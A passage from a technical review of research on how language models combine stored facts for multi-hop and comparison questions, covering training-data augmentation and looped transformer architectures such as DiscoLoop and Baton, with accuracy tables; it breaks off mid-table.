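The model can learn to classify months directly, but this takes far more training than the task seems to need. With 10,000 people in the training data, it reached just 75.9% accuracy, even though there are only 12 months. When comparing majors, it did barely better than guessing even with 2.5 million training examples. Adding examples with the major written out also did little to improve direct answers.

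The question about even months is close to a two-hop question, with October as the bridge between Anya and "even". All the test people are new, but the second step always uses the same 12 facts, and each month came up for about 4,000 people in training. We would expect the model to succeed here if the second fact needs compositional exposure. The results for majors fit this explanation less well, because each major came up for about 500 people, which seems like enough, yet the model hardly learned to use the scores directly.

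Allen-Zhu and Li saw similar weaknesses in GPT-4. It knew the birth dates of the celebrities they asked about 99% of the time. When they asked it to compare two people born between 1900 and 1950, it was right 71.1% of the time, but only 52.3% for people born between 1900 and 1910. They suggest that the older group appears less often in training data. Another possibility is that dates within one decade are simply closer together, so that a vague impression of when someone lived is no longer enough. (This was the GPT-4 of 2023, and some recent models can add numbers they have recalled without writing them down.)

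### Recalling two facts side by side

Comparison is easier to generalise than composition, at least in small models trained for long enough. Wang and colleagues tested both using randomly generated facts. For the comparison task, they gave 1,000 entities a value from 1 to 20 on each of 20 attributes, such as age. The model learned all 20,000 facts individually, but the comparisons in its training data used only 18,000 of them. After training far past the point of memorisation, it could also compare entities using the other 2,000. In the composition task, their model never correctly answered a two-hop question built from facts that had appeared only individually.

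The difference lies in what the upper layers have to know. Suppose that Ada's age value is 12 and Ben's is 7, and that, as in the earlier example, Ada's mentor is Ben and Ben's friend is Dot:

| Layers | Comparison: "age Ada Ben" | Composition: "Ada mentor friend" |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | At "Ada", recall 12. At "Ben", recall 7. | At "mentor", recall Ben. |
| Upper | See that 12 is more than 7, and answer "older". | Recall that Ben's friend is Dot, and answer "Dot". |

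In a comparison, the question names both people, so the model can look up both facts in parallel. The same lower layers do both lookups, so one copy of each fact is enough. The upper layers only need to learn the order of the 20 values, and every comparison in training helps them learn it. In composition, the second lookup can't start until the first is finished. Wang and colleagues found the parallel lookup by tracing the model's computations, as they had done for composition.

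The failure on majors seems odd on this account, since two people's majors can also be looked up in parallel. The experiments differ in several ways that might matter. Wang and colleagues trained on facts and comparisons together from the start, and they named the attribute before the entities, so the model could look it up as soon as it reached each one. Allen-Zhu and Li added the questions after the biographies, asked about people who had never appeared in any question, and used 100 scores instead of 20. Parallel lookup makes generalisation possible, but evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to generalise.

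A model that does learn to compare entities can do it well, even in a harder version of the task where Wang and colleagues never stated some entities' values. The model had to work out how two such entities compared from their comparisons with others, and it was right 99.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. It had inferred most of the missing values without being trained to do so. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the relevant facts in its prompt, was right 37.3% of the time at best, and only 12.0% when it wrote out its reasoning on the same facts.

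### When writing out the steps helps

In all of these failures, the model has stored a fact but can recall it only from the cues it learned. It can recall the birth year after the month and day, the description after the name, and Hay's birthplace after reading "Hay". The model's limited depth also hinders composition, but not comparison. Reversal fails instead because no layer contains an entry that leads from the description to the name.

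Written steps help when the model can write the words it needs for the next lookup, such as "Hay" or "communications". To recall Daphne Barrington's film in the forward direction, the model would have to start with her name, which is the answer to the reversed question.

A model can sometimes answer a reversed question by breaking it into forward steps. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could give the sentence that follows a given one in *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time, but the preceding sentence only 0.8% of the time. Yet it could find the preceding verse in the Bible by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one, and reciting the verse with that number. Verse numbers appear both before and after the verses in online texts, so recalling a number from its verse and recalling a verse from its number are both forward steps.

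Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason about its own knowledge. They taught it invented facts, showed it examples of useful reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. On syllogisms, which combine two facts much as a two-hop question does, the trained model did about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt. It also did well on reversals that it could solve indirectly, using other facts. The skill carried over to a second set of invented facts not used in the reasoning training, whereas adding worked-out inferences to the training data helped only with the facts they covered.

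Reversals without a detour also improved, but the results remained far below those with the facts in the prompt. The model had learned to guess and check. In one trace, the question describes a record-breaking free-diver who swam with the Kraken. The model recalls an architect, a hoverboard racer, a mystery writer and at least 15 others, and checks each with an ordinary forward lookup. It rejects each one because the description doesn't fit, and checks two of them twice.

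Guessing and checking fails if the model never produces the right name or if it recalls that person's description incorrectly. Chaudhry and colleagues made the first failure less likely by training the model to produce random names from the list, which had only 120 names. A model searching Allen-Zhu and Li's 100,000 biographies this way, with no clue to narrow them down, would need to check about 50,000 people on average.

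## Changing the training data to produce latent composition

If a model can use a fact as a second hop only after training on it in that position, the obvious remedy is to add two-hop examples to the training data, which requires no change to the transformer. This is practical only if examples about some people also help the model answer questions about others, or if examples covering everyone are easy to produce.

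### Two-hop sentences in pretraining

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people for *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. Each had the same six kinds of detail as the people in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, plus one friend and one enemy. The researchers split the people into two groups of 50,000, keeping each person in the same group as their friend and enemy. They pretrained models on five versions of everyone's biography and on two-hop text that included only one group, the exposed people. The unexposed people never appeared in the two-hop text, even as a bridge.

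The two-hop text came in four forms. Here they are for Marcus Halloway, whose friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford:

| | Bridge left out | Bridge named |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford. | Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford. |
| Record | Marcus Halloway; friend's birth city; Ashford | Marcus Halloway; friend; Delia Crane; birth city; Ashford |

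After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the models on questions about three-quarters of the exposed people. They then tested them on the remaining exposed people and on the unexposed ones, without a chain of thought. These are the accuracies of a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, for the baseline and all nine formats:

| Added to pretraining | Exposed, one-hop | Exposed, two-hop | Unexposed, one-hop | Unexposed, two-hop |
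|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| One-hop records | 97% | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Sentences, bridge left out | 83% | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Sentences, bridge named | 96% | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Records, bridge left out | 96% | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| Records, bridge named | 97% | 2% | 37% | 2% |
| Both kinds of record | 98% | 69% | 48% | 1% |
| Both kinds of sentence | 89% | 68% | 79% | 1% |
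| All four two-hop forms | 99% | 76% | 82% | 1% |
| All four, plus one-hop records | 98% | 71% | 80% | 1% |

No format helped with the unexposed people, and missing knowledge doesn't explain the failure. With records that omitted the bridge, a Llama-style model of the same size had 99% one-hop accuracy for unexposed people but only 1% two-hop accuracy.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model needs compositional exposure in pretraining to answer two-hop questions directly. Their experiment supports this for questions in which both facts are unexposed. It doesn't cover questions with only one unexposed fact, and models answered some of those in experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues.

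The 76% for exposed people is also weaker evidence of composition than it looks. The test questions did not appear in fine-tuning, but the two-hop pretraining text covered the whole exposed group, and the paper does not describe withholding any two-hop facts about these people. The pretraining text may therefore have included the fact that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford, in which case the model only had to recall it.

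With all four forms, the model answered 60% of two-hop questions when it knew both separate facts, compared with 76% overall. If the two figures cover the same questions, the model did better when it was missing a fact, which would also suggest that it had memorised answers. The figures may not be comparable, though, because a one-hop accuracy of 99% leaves very few questions with a missing fact. Three-hop accuracy never rose above 2%, even for exposed people. Karmim and colleagues think the added text creates associations for particular people and does not teach a reusable way of combining facts.

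#### Why naming the bridge didn't help

On their own, sentences that name the bridge left two-hop accuracy at 2%, although the researchers had expected them to make the bridge easier to retrieve.

The likely reason is that they make the training task too easy. When the model has to predict "Ashford", it has just read "Delia Crane" and can use what it already knows about her. Training therefore does little to teach it to get from "Marcus Halloway's friend" to Ashford without seeing her name, which the test question requires. Naming the bridge did seem to help somewhat when combined with sentences that left it out, as accuracy rose from 54% to 68%.

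In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found a similar effect when they taught Qwen 2.5 models invented news items. The models learned well from questions and answers about an item, but learned almost nothing when the item came before the question and answer in the same training conversation. They call this contextual shadowing. If the context already makes the answer easy to predict, training does little to make the model store it. The effect is not absolute, since Llama answered some questions about Russ after training on documents that contained both facts in order.

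#### The cost to one-hop recall

Adding records without the bridge cut one-hop accuracy for unexposed people from 97% to 40%. Karmim and colleagues attribute the drop to dilution, because two-hop text made up 70% of each training batch and biographies only 30%. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because with the same proportions, one-hop accuracy was 75% when they used sentences instead of records, and 99% in the Llama-style model.

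Recall fell most for names. With all four forms of two-hop text, recall of a person's friend fell from 86% to 60%, while recall of birthdays fell only from 92% to 88%. There are 100,000 possible friends, many with the same first name, so the model probably needs more repetition to keep them apart. This is a drawback for a method meant to improve composition, because the friend is the bridge between the two facts.

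Adding the two-hop examples only during fine-tuning gave worse results. After the researchers updated all the weights of a model pretrained only on biographies, it correctly answered 99% of two-hop questions about exposed people, but its one-hop accuracy for the unexposed group fell to 1%.

The results for the nine formats come from small models. Karmim and colleagues also trained models with 354 and 774 million parameters on the biographies alone, and these too scored 1% on two-hop questions about unexposed people. They argue that adding parameters cannot make up for a missing training signal. However, OLMo, with 7 billion parameters, partly succeeded with its new mayors, which is a reason to test this claim before accepting it.

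### How many examples a graph can supply

In the earlier example with Ben, three facts lead to him and three lead on from him. Any of the first three can combine with any of the others, so these six facts give nine two-hop questions. In general, the number of two-hop questions is

$$\sum_b \text{in}(b)\times\text{out}(b),$$

where the sum runs over all possible bridges $b$, $\text{in}(b)$ is the number of facts that lead to $b$, and $\text{out}(b)$ is the number that lead on. The total grows much faster than the number of facts:

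| Facts leading to the bridge | Facts leading on | One-hop facts | Two-hop questions | Questions per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 4 |

Russ and Hay are in the top row, so adding more couples could not have raised the ratio of two-hop to one-hop facts in their world above 0.5. In Karmim and colleagues' graph, each person has eight one-hop facts and 16 two-hop facts, a ratio of 2. Wang, Yue and colleagues' model slowly learned to compose in a random world with a ratio of 7.2.

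Real datasets can be as sparse as the one with Russ and Hay. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, put the ratio at about 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a collection of questions based on Wikipedia. They had a language model invent more facts and questions, which increased the data from 200 facts and 100 two-hop questions to 800 facts and 5,000 questions, a ratio of 6.25. Some of the additions were false, but a model can still learn from them how facts combine.

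They then trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on the enlarged dataset. It answered 93% of new questions that combined exposed facts, but only 7% of OOD questions. On OOD comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, it scored 96%. The paper's headline accuracy of nearly 100% is for comparison questions. Raising the ratio therefore taught the model to combine exposed facts in new ways, but it could barely do the same with facts it had seen only on their own.

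### More hops need far more data

Each extra hop multiplies the number of possible questions. If every entity has $R$ facts, one for each relation, $E$ starting entities give $E\times R^k$ questions with $k$ hops. Ten people with three relations each give 90 two-hop questions and 270 three-hop ones. With six relations, the totals are 360 and 2,160.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much of this a model has to see. Their larger dataset has 500 people and 20 relations such as "instructor" and "advisor", and its questions start from 100 of those people. They trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models from scratch on all the one-hop facts and a random sample of the questions, then tested them on other questions. They counted a task as learned when accuracy passed 80%:

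| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

The number of questions needed rose tenfold with each added hop, even though the share fell by half. Half the listed amount wasn't enough for the three-hop or four-hop task. With 1 million four-hop questions, the model scored 6.3%, and with 2 million it scored 100%. Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, which fits these figures, but there are only three of them. The two-hop figure is also uncertain, because 20,000 was the smallest sample they tried and fewer might have been enough. On this dataset, a pretrained GPT-2 needed the same amounts.

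Most of the extra training data is needed to cover the variety of relations. When Yao and colleagues used only one relation for the first hop and one for the second, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. It still had to follow a chain of four facts, but had far fewer combinations of relations to learn.

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) studies models that generalise by matching patterns in their training data. It proves that, in two-hop tasks with $n$ tokens, the number of examples these models need to cover every new combination of exposed facts grows as $n^c$, with $c$ between 2 and 2.5. Doubling the number of tokens therefore requires at least four times as many examples. The paper also reports that model size makes little difference.

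#### What a curriculum changes

Yao and colleagues reduced the number of training questions needed by teaching shorter chains first. The model trained on two-hop questions, then on two-hop and three-hop questions together, and finally on a mix that also included four-hop questions. This reduced the number of four-hop questions it needed from 2 million to 100,000. With the 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions, the total was 232,000.

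The shorter questions had to come first. When the researchers mixed them with the four-hop questions from the start, the model still needed 2 million four-hop questions. With the curriculum, the model learns the early lookups in its lower layers and then adds later ones above them, instead of having to learn the whole chain at once. Even with the curriculum, longer chains needed more data, with 40,000 questions for three hops and 100,000 for four.

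In these experiments, models needed enough layers no matter how much data they were trained on. On a smaller version of the two-hop task, a two-layer model scored 31% and a three-layer model scored 96%.

The models can reuse what they learn to answer questions about combinations of relations they have never seen for a given person, which requires more than recalling stored answers. But almost every fact in the test questions also appears in the training questions, and Yao and colleagues did not test facts that the models had seen only in isolation.

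### Random walks over a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities. A random walk starts at one entity and repeatedly follows a randomly chosen link to another. A walk of two links provides the facts for a two-hop question, so examples are easy to produce. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes generating about 10 million questions for each number of hops up to four from walks through Wikidata5M, a large graph drawn from Wikidata. Fixed templates for the graph's 822 relations turn the walks into English.

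Misra, Nogueira dos Santos and Shakeri (2023), in *Triggering Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering in Language Models*, trained T5 models on walks of this kind. They first fine-tuned them on the one-hop facts the models would need. For the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, this raised one-hop accuracy from 8.8% to 43.6% but two-hop accuracy only from 12.9% to 13.5%.

They then froze the model and trained a soft prompt, a short sequence of learned vectors placed before the input. The model had to write out the whole path, including the bridge, from a starting entity and two relations. A second soft prompt extracted the entity and relations from an ordinary question, and with both prompts two-hop accuracy reached 29.4%. The researchers had kept the test paths out of training, so the model had learned a procedure that worked on new combinations of known facts. But the model names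 the bridge before it answers, so this is a compact chain of thought and not latent composition. The method also failed to beat ordinary fine-tuning in a model with 770 million parameters.

Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Reasoning Ability of Language Models*, tested answers without written steps. They trained small transformers from scratch on walks through five knowledge graphs, then asked them for links missing from the graphs. For example, if A is B's son and B is C's son, the model should work out that A is C's grandchild. Accuracy rose sharply when the maximum length of the walks increased from one fact to five. For most graphs it then peaked and fell slightly, probably because long walks bring in unrelated facts.

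These walks name every bridge, as did the sentences that failed for Marcus Halloway's friend. The results may differ because the question here uses "grandchild", a relation of its own that the training data states directly for other people, so the model can learn which chains of relations usually go with it. A model can also do fairly well by favouring entities that often appear near A in the walks. Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues explain their results by saying that many paths each add some support for an answer, and that paths that are good evidence for the relation get more weight.

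That would be a reusable rule about relations, but the experiment can't show whether it works for new entities because, as Karmim and colleagues point out, the entities in the training walks weren't strictly separated from those in the test.

### Having a model write the implications

A language model can read ordinary documents, which don't come with a knowledge graph, and write down what they imply. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) describes a version of this in which the model generates its own training data. The model writes statements that a document implies or contradicts, estimates how likely each is to be true, and selects the most probable logically consistent set. The researchers then fine-tune the model on that set.

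Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using facts that Gemini 1.5 Flash could not have known. They replaced the words in real facts about animals and objects with nonsense, so that "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". A model then added to the training data in two ways. It rephrased and reversed single sentences, and it wrote out conclusions linking whole documents to the rest of the training set, which it had in its prompt. From "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony" (warm-blooded), it could conclude that gruds are rony.

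Fine-tuning on the enlarged data clearly improved accuracy on reversals and on two-step deductions like this one. It often did better than putting the original documents in the model's prompt. The hardest questions were about categories for which the training data gave only one fact, the larger category they belong to. These questions remained difficult even with the added data, which fits the suggestion that a model has difficulty connecting entities it has learned little about, such as Hay.

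In this method, the model combines the two facts when it writes the new sentences, with both facts in front of it. Fine-tuning then only has to store "gruds are rony" as a one-hop fact. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the model has become better at combining facts it has stored separately. In Chaudhry and colleagues' later experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash, written inferences helped only with the facts they covered, which suggests that the model hasn't become better at this.

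#### Better storage of new documents

Other researchers use written implications mainly to help models remember what they read. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on short passages and asked questions about them without showing the passages again:

| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
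| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and implications after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

For the last row, the researchers rewarded the model for writing implications that led to better answers after fine-tuning. It learned to break each passage into simple facts. The model therefore carries over a skill at preparing training data to new passages, while the fine-tuning itself teaches it answers about the passage it is trained on. Accuracy on earlier passages declined as the researchers taught the model new ones in sequence. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) uses the same prompt to write up to 30 implications per passage and adds the passage itself.

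*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) introduces EntiGraph, a method that lists the entities in a small collection of documents and has a language model write about how they relate. The researchers used it to generate up to 455 million tokens from about 1 million tokens of source text, and accuracy on questions about the documents kept improving as the amount of generated text grew. With paraphrases alone, accuracy levelled off early. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports the same contrast.

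EntiGraph doesn't run out of new material as quickly, partly because a text that mentions 20 entities contains 190 pairs of them. Some of those pairs will be the two ends of a two-hop question. If the model writes a paragraph about how Russ is connected to Showing, later training can store that connection directly. The improvement again applies to the entities covered, and the questions were not designed to separate composition from better recall.

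Some of Park and colleagues' questions are harder to answer from a stored conclusion. One of their 75 news items announced a new operation, "addiplication", defined as $(x+y)\cdot y$, and the model had to find the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Training worked best on questions that the model wrote about each item and then answered with the item in its prompt. This brought the larger Qwen 2.5 models close to the accuracy they reached with the news in the prompt, at least in mathematics and coding. A model that can apply the definition to new numbers has learned something reusable about addiplication, but it relies on arithmetic it already knew and would need new training data for the next invented operation.

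Covering the two-hop questions would be much harder with a large body of text. A model can write that Russ's spouse was born in Showing only if the documents about Russ and Hay are both in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues could put such pairs together because their largest training set had only 2,200 short documents. In a pretraining corpus of billions of documents, someone would first have to find the pairs worth combining.

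## Looped transformers: letting both hops use the same layers

Instead of storing a fact twice, a model could go back to the layers that already hold it. A looped transformer (or recurrent-depth transformer) sends the prompt through the same stack of layers several times before it answers. If $H^{(0)}$ contains the embeddings of the prompt's tokens and $f$ is the whole stack, then

$$H^{(k+1)}=f\big(H^{(k)}\big),\qquad k=0,1,\dots,K-1,$$

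and the model takes its answer from $H^{(K)}$. With $K=1$, this is an ordinary transformer. A four-layer stack that runs twice does as much computation as eight separate layers, but with half as many layer weights.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) uses the "Imagine" question to explain why looping should help. If the model identifies Lennon only after passing the layer that stores his marriage, the loop runs that layer again with Lennon in the hidden state. The second pass can look up any fact that the first pass could. This should solve the problem of depth-local storage, where a fact is stored in particular layers and other layers cannot look it up. But the hidden state may still represent the bridge entity (here, Lennon) in a form that the layers cannot use.

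### Facts that never appeared in a two-hop example

Kohli and colleagues built a random world the same size as the one Wang, Yue and colleagues used. They left 5% of the facts out of every two-hop example and built 273,600 such examples from the rest. They then trained four-layer stacks that ran one, two, four or eight times, computing the loss only on the answer.

The looped models learned to answer questions whose two facts had each appeared only on their own in training, such as "Fay mentor boss" in the earlier example. The single-pass model and an ordinary eight-layer transformer never did. Learning took about 7,000 epochs (runs through the training data) with two passes but only about 2,000 with four, which also took less actual time.

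The four-pass model learned in three stages:

1. It memorised the training examples.
2. It began to answer new questions made from exposed facts.
3. After its accuracy on those questions was nearly perfect, it began to answer questions made from unexposed facts.

Kohli and colleagues used the logit lens to compare a two-pass model with the ordinary eight-layer one. In the first stage, the looped model produced answers with no reliable sign of the bridge. In the second, the bridge appeared before the answer. The ordinary model never reached the third stage. Its bridge became readable around layer 5 for exposed facts but only around layer 7 for unexposed ones, which left almost no layers for a second hop. Wang, Yue and colleagues had found the bridge by layer 5 for both kinds of fact, so a late bridge may not be a general feature of these failures. If the upper layers lack the second fact,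 that would explain both sets of results.

Wang, Yue and colleagues had already tried a form of looping, in which the lower four and upper four layers shared their weights. Zhang and Chen note that this model slowly learned to answer OOD questions, with 12.6 two-hop examples per fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tested the same design with 7.2 examples per exposed fact and scored the four types of question separately:

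| Model and facts | Ada's mentor's rival (both exposed) | Fay's mentor's friend (first unexposed) | Ada's mentor's boss (second unexposed) | Fay's mentor's boss (both unexposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, random facts | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, random facts | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, Wikidata facts | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata facts | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

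An ordinary transformer scores close to zero in the last two columns on random facts. The Wikidata results show that looping also works on real relations expressed in English, although the researchers chose an unusually dense set of facts, starting from 100 well-connected people and their neighbours to get enough two-hop questions per fact. The number of layers also mattered. With only two layers in the stack, accuracy on questions with two unexposed facts was about 10% and unstable.

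### Longer chains and too many passes

A looped model can run more passes when it answers than it did in training. Kohli and colleagues tested whether the extra passes let it follow longer chains. They used a smaller world of 200 entities and 10 relations, and added questions with one more hop each time a model passed 95% on the current length.

A model trained with six passes learned chains of up to 13 hops, and one trained with eight passes learned up to 16. When Kohli and colleagues ran them with extra passes, the first could answer questions with up to 17 hops and the second up to 24. Models trained with four passes or fewer gained nothing from extra ones. Ordinary transformers learned longer chains when they had more layers, but even with 24 layers they could not handle chains longer than those in their training data.

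The model that Kohli and colleagues followed most closely needed more than 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, but each further hop, up to 22, took fewer than 8,000. This suggests that it had learned a procedure it could repeat. However, the model had seen every fact in these longer chains combined with other facts during training, so the experiment tests whether a model can extend a chain, not whether it can use facts it has seen only on their own.

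In an earlier version of the experiment, the models seemed to generalize even further, with those trained on chains of up to 40 hops doing well at 80. But when Kohli and colleagues replaced hidden states one at a time, they found that the answer depended mainly on the last few relations. In a random graph, different entities can have the same friend or the same boss, so chains from different starting points tend to merge, and the final relations can almost determine where they end. They removed this shortcut by rebuilding the graph so that no two entities had the same object for any relation. The results for 17 and 24 hops come from the rebuilt graph.

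Adding passes eventually hurts performance, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. They found that the right answer's scoring lead over the strongest wrong answer grew with each pass, peaked, and then shrank. The lead peaked lower for longer chains, so a smaller decline could make the model answer wrongly. Training with a random number of passes, between two and eight, slowed the decline.

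A model can also stop automatically once another pass barely changes its prediction. This rule alone often stopped the model too early, because a prediction can be stable but still uncertain. Kohli and colleagues got better results by also requiring the model to be confident.

These models were sensitive to their starting weights. Kohli and colleagues started some weights at zero, so each pass initially left the hidden states unchanged. With ordinary random initialization, five runs of the same five-pass model behaved very differently, and some gained nothing from extra passes.

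### When the bridge entity has never been a bridge

In Kohli and colleagues' two-hop test, the facts had not appeared in any two-hop training example, but each entity had been the bridge in about 137 such examples on average. Fu and colleagues removed this help by using two graphs with the same 50 relations but no entities in common. Each graph had 500 entities and 5,000 facts. Their models trained on all the one-hop facts from both graphs, plus 10,000 two-hop examples from the first graph only. The OOD questions all came from the second graph.

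On this test, a plain looped transformer with two passes answered only 8.3% of out-of-distribution questions, but 71.1% of new questions about the first graph. It did not seem to have memorised its training answers. After one pass, it answered every one-hop question but only 8.8% of the two-hop training questions. After the second pass, it answered all of those two-hop questions.

The first hop worked on both graphs. After the first pass, the state at the first relation gave the correct bridge a probability of almost exactly 1. But the cosine similarity between that state and the bridge's token embedding was only 0.33 on the first graph and 0.27 on the second. The second pass therefore received an input quite different from what the layers had learned to process.

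Fu and colleagues then changed this one state between the passes, without any further training. They found the token $\hat b$ that the state made most likely and mixed in its embedding $W[\hat b]$, rescaled to a suitable size:

$$h\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(W[\hat b]\big).$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, OOD accuracy rose to 25.9%. With $\alpha$ around 0.5, accuracy on both graphs was close to 100%. Because the model had identified the bridge on its own and the intervention supplied no new facts, this is strong evidence that the form of the bridge caused most of the model's remaining errors.

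#### DiscoLoop

The intervention relies on knowing where the bridge will appear. Fu and colleagues turned it into an architecture, DiscoLoop, that adds an embedding at every position between passes:

$$\tilde H^{(k)}=H^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(\Phi(H^{(k)})\big),\qquad \Phi(h)=\sum_v p_v(h)\,W[v].$$

$p_v(h)$ is the probability that the state $h$ gives to token $v$. If the state makes "Ben" almost certain, $\Phi(h)$ is almost exactly the embedding of "Ben". If the probability is spread over several tokens, $\Phi(h)$ is a weighted average of their embeddings. RMSNorm rescales the result, and $\alpha$, which can be fixed or learned for each position, controls how much of it the model adds. The next pass starts from $\tilde H^{(k)}$, so it receives the intermediate result in much the same form as a written word, along with whatever else the hidden state contains.

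DiscoLoop reached nearly 100% accuracy on both graphs. For the first few hundred epochs it memorised, and the first pass alone could answer the two-hop training questions. Around epoch 500, the first pass lost this ability just as accuracy on new questions jumped. The model had begun to do the second hop in the second pass.

Fu and colleagues also tried the task in English, with sentences such as "Finley's teacher's wife is Charlie" and with questions that mention the relations in the opposite order. DiscoLoop answered about 95% of OOD questions correctly in both formats, while the plain loop did poorly, especially when the order was reversed. On three-hop OOD questions, DiscoLoop scored about 65% and the plain loop almost 0%.

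### Baton and the cost of predicting every word

Zhang and Chen trained DiscoLoop on the same two-graph task, but its OOD accuracy never rose above 2% in 32 runs. Some runs used Fu and colleagues' strings of symbols, and others used short sentences such as "Ada 's mentor 's rival is Eve." They also varied the learning rate, the strength of the added embedding and other settings.

In these runs, the model took a shortcut that DiscoLoop makes possible by adding an embedding at every position, including the one where the model has to answer. If the first pass has memorised that Ada's mentor's rival is Eve, it can send the embedding of "Eve" to the second, which only has to copy it. The training answers are then correct, so training puts no pressure on the model to learn a second hop.

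To check this, Zhang and Chen replaced the embedding at the answer position with that of a wrong entity. The model then answered with that entity on 99% of the training questions and every test question. When they replaced the embedding of the bridge instead, at most 1% of answers changed to match the new bridge. They also trained DiscoLoop without the added embedding at the answer position. Two such runs on the symbolic task finished with OOD accuracies of 97% and 100%.

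Fu and colleagues' DiscoLoop also initially answered from its first pass, but later stopped. Zhang and Chen do not know why theirs never stopped. The cause may be their model size or one of their training settings, which they had to choose themselves because Fu and colleagues do not report them for this task.

#### Three conditions

Zhang and Chen's own models, called Baton, give each position an extra slot. During the first pass, the slot holds the embedding of the word at that position. Between passes, the model replaces it with the embedding of a word it predicts, such as the bridge. Only later positions can read the slot, so the answer position can pick up "Ben" from an earlier slot without getting back its own first guess.

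From the design of Baton and the failures they saw, Zhang and Chen arrived at three conditions that support OOD composition, including the two described earlier:

1. Both hops use the computation that answers one-hop questions.
2. The bridge enters the second hop as its token embedding.
3. The answer position cannot read an embedding of the answer that the model formed in the first pass.

An ordinary transformer violates the first condition, a plain loop violates the second, and DiscoLoop violates the third. To test the second condition separately, Zhang and Chen put the bridge's hidden state in the slot instead of its embedding. Out-of-distribution accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 2%, although the model still predicted the right bridge for at least 99.9% of the questions.

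#### From answers to whole sentences

For the Baton models, it mattered whether they trained only on the answer or on every word, as ordinary language models do (next-token training). The first figure in each cell below is the average peak OOD accuracy, and the second is the accuracy near the end of training:

| Baton version | How it forms the bridge | Trained on answers only | Trained on every word |
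|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | In the ordinary hidden states | 100%, then 99% | 0%, then 0% |
| Baton-Q | In separate states, one position early | 85%, then 29% | 69%, then 12% |
| Baton-Q₀ | In separate states | 99%, then 99% | 78%, then 49% |

Baton-Q declines even when it trains only on answers. It places the bridge one position early, so it can copy the answers in one-hop sentences from a slot, which violates the third condition.

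Baton-H fails on whole sentences because the state after a phrase like "Ada 's mentor 's" should represent Ben, but the loss trains it to predict the next word, a relation such as "rival". When Zhang and Chen removed only this target from the loss, the model learned to answer OOD questions in all four runs. Accuracy peaked at 93% on average, then fell to about 6%.

Baton-Q₀ avoids the conflict by forming the bridge in separate states that don't have to predict the next word. It also loses accuracy, though it retains both facts. Late in training, it still answered every one-hop question about the second graph, and in nearly all runs it found the right bridge for at least 86% of the OOD questions. Inserting the correct bridge by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, so the errors come mainly from the second hop.

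Zhang and Chen traced part of the decline to the same target, the relation that follows a description of the bridge. In one experiment, they trained the model to give equal probabilities to all the possible next words instead of predicting the one that happened to come next. When they also removed the relation target, OOD accuracy stayed at about 99%. With ordinary next-word targets, removing it raised the final accuracy only from 49% to 61%. They don't know how predicting a relation damages the second hop.

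This could be a serious problem for looped language models, because ordinary text often describes someone and then continues with another relation. But the evidence comes from one sentence pattern and models with about 3.4 million parameters. The result also depends on how a model represents word order. With rotary positions, which Llama models use, Baton-Q₀ fell from 99% to 82% even when it trained only on answers.

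### Why the plain loop works in some experiments

The papers seem to disagree about whether looping alone is enough, but they set tests of very different difficulty. The comparison below leaves out DiscoLoop and Baton, and uses the GPT-style model on random facts from *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*:

| Study | Facts left out of two-hop examples | Two-hop examples per exposed fact | Average times a test bridge had been a bridge in training | Plain loop on OOD questions |
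|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli and colleagues | 5%, same graph | 7.2 | 137 | Succeeds |
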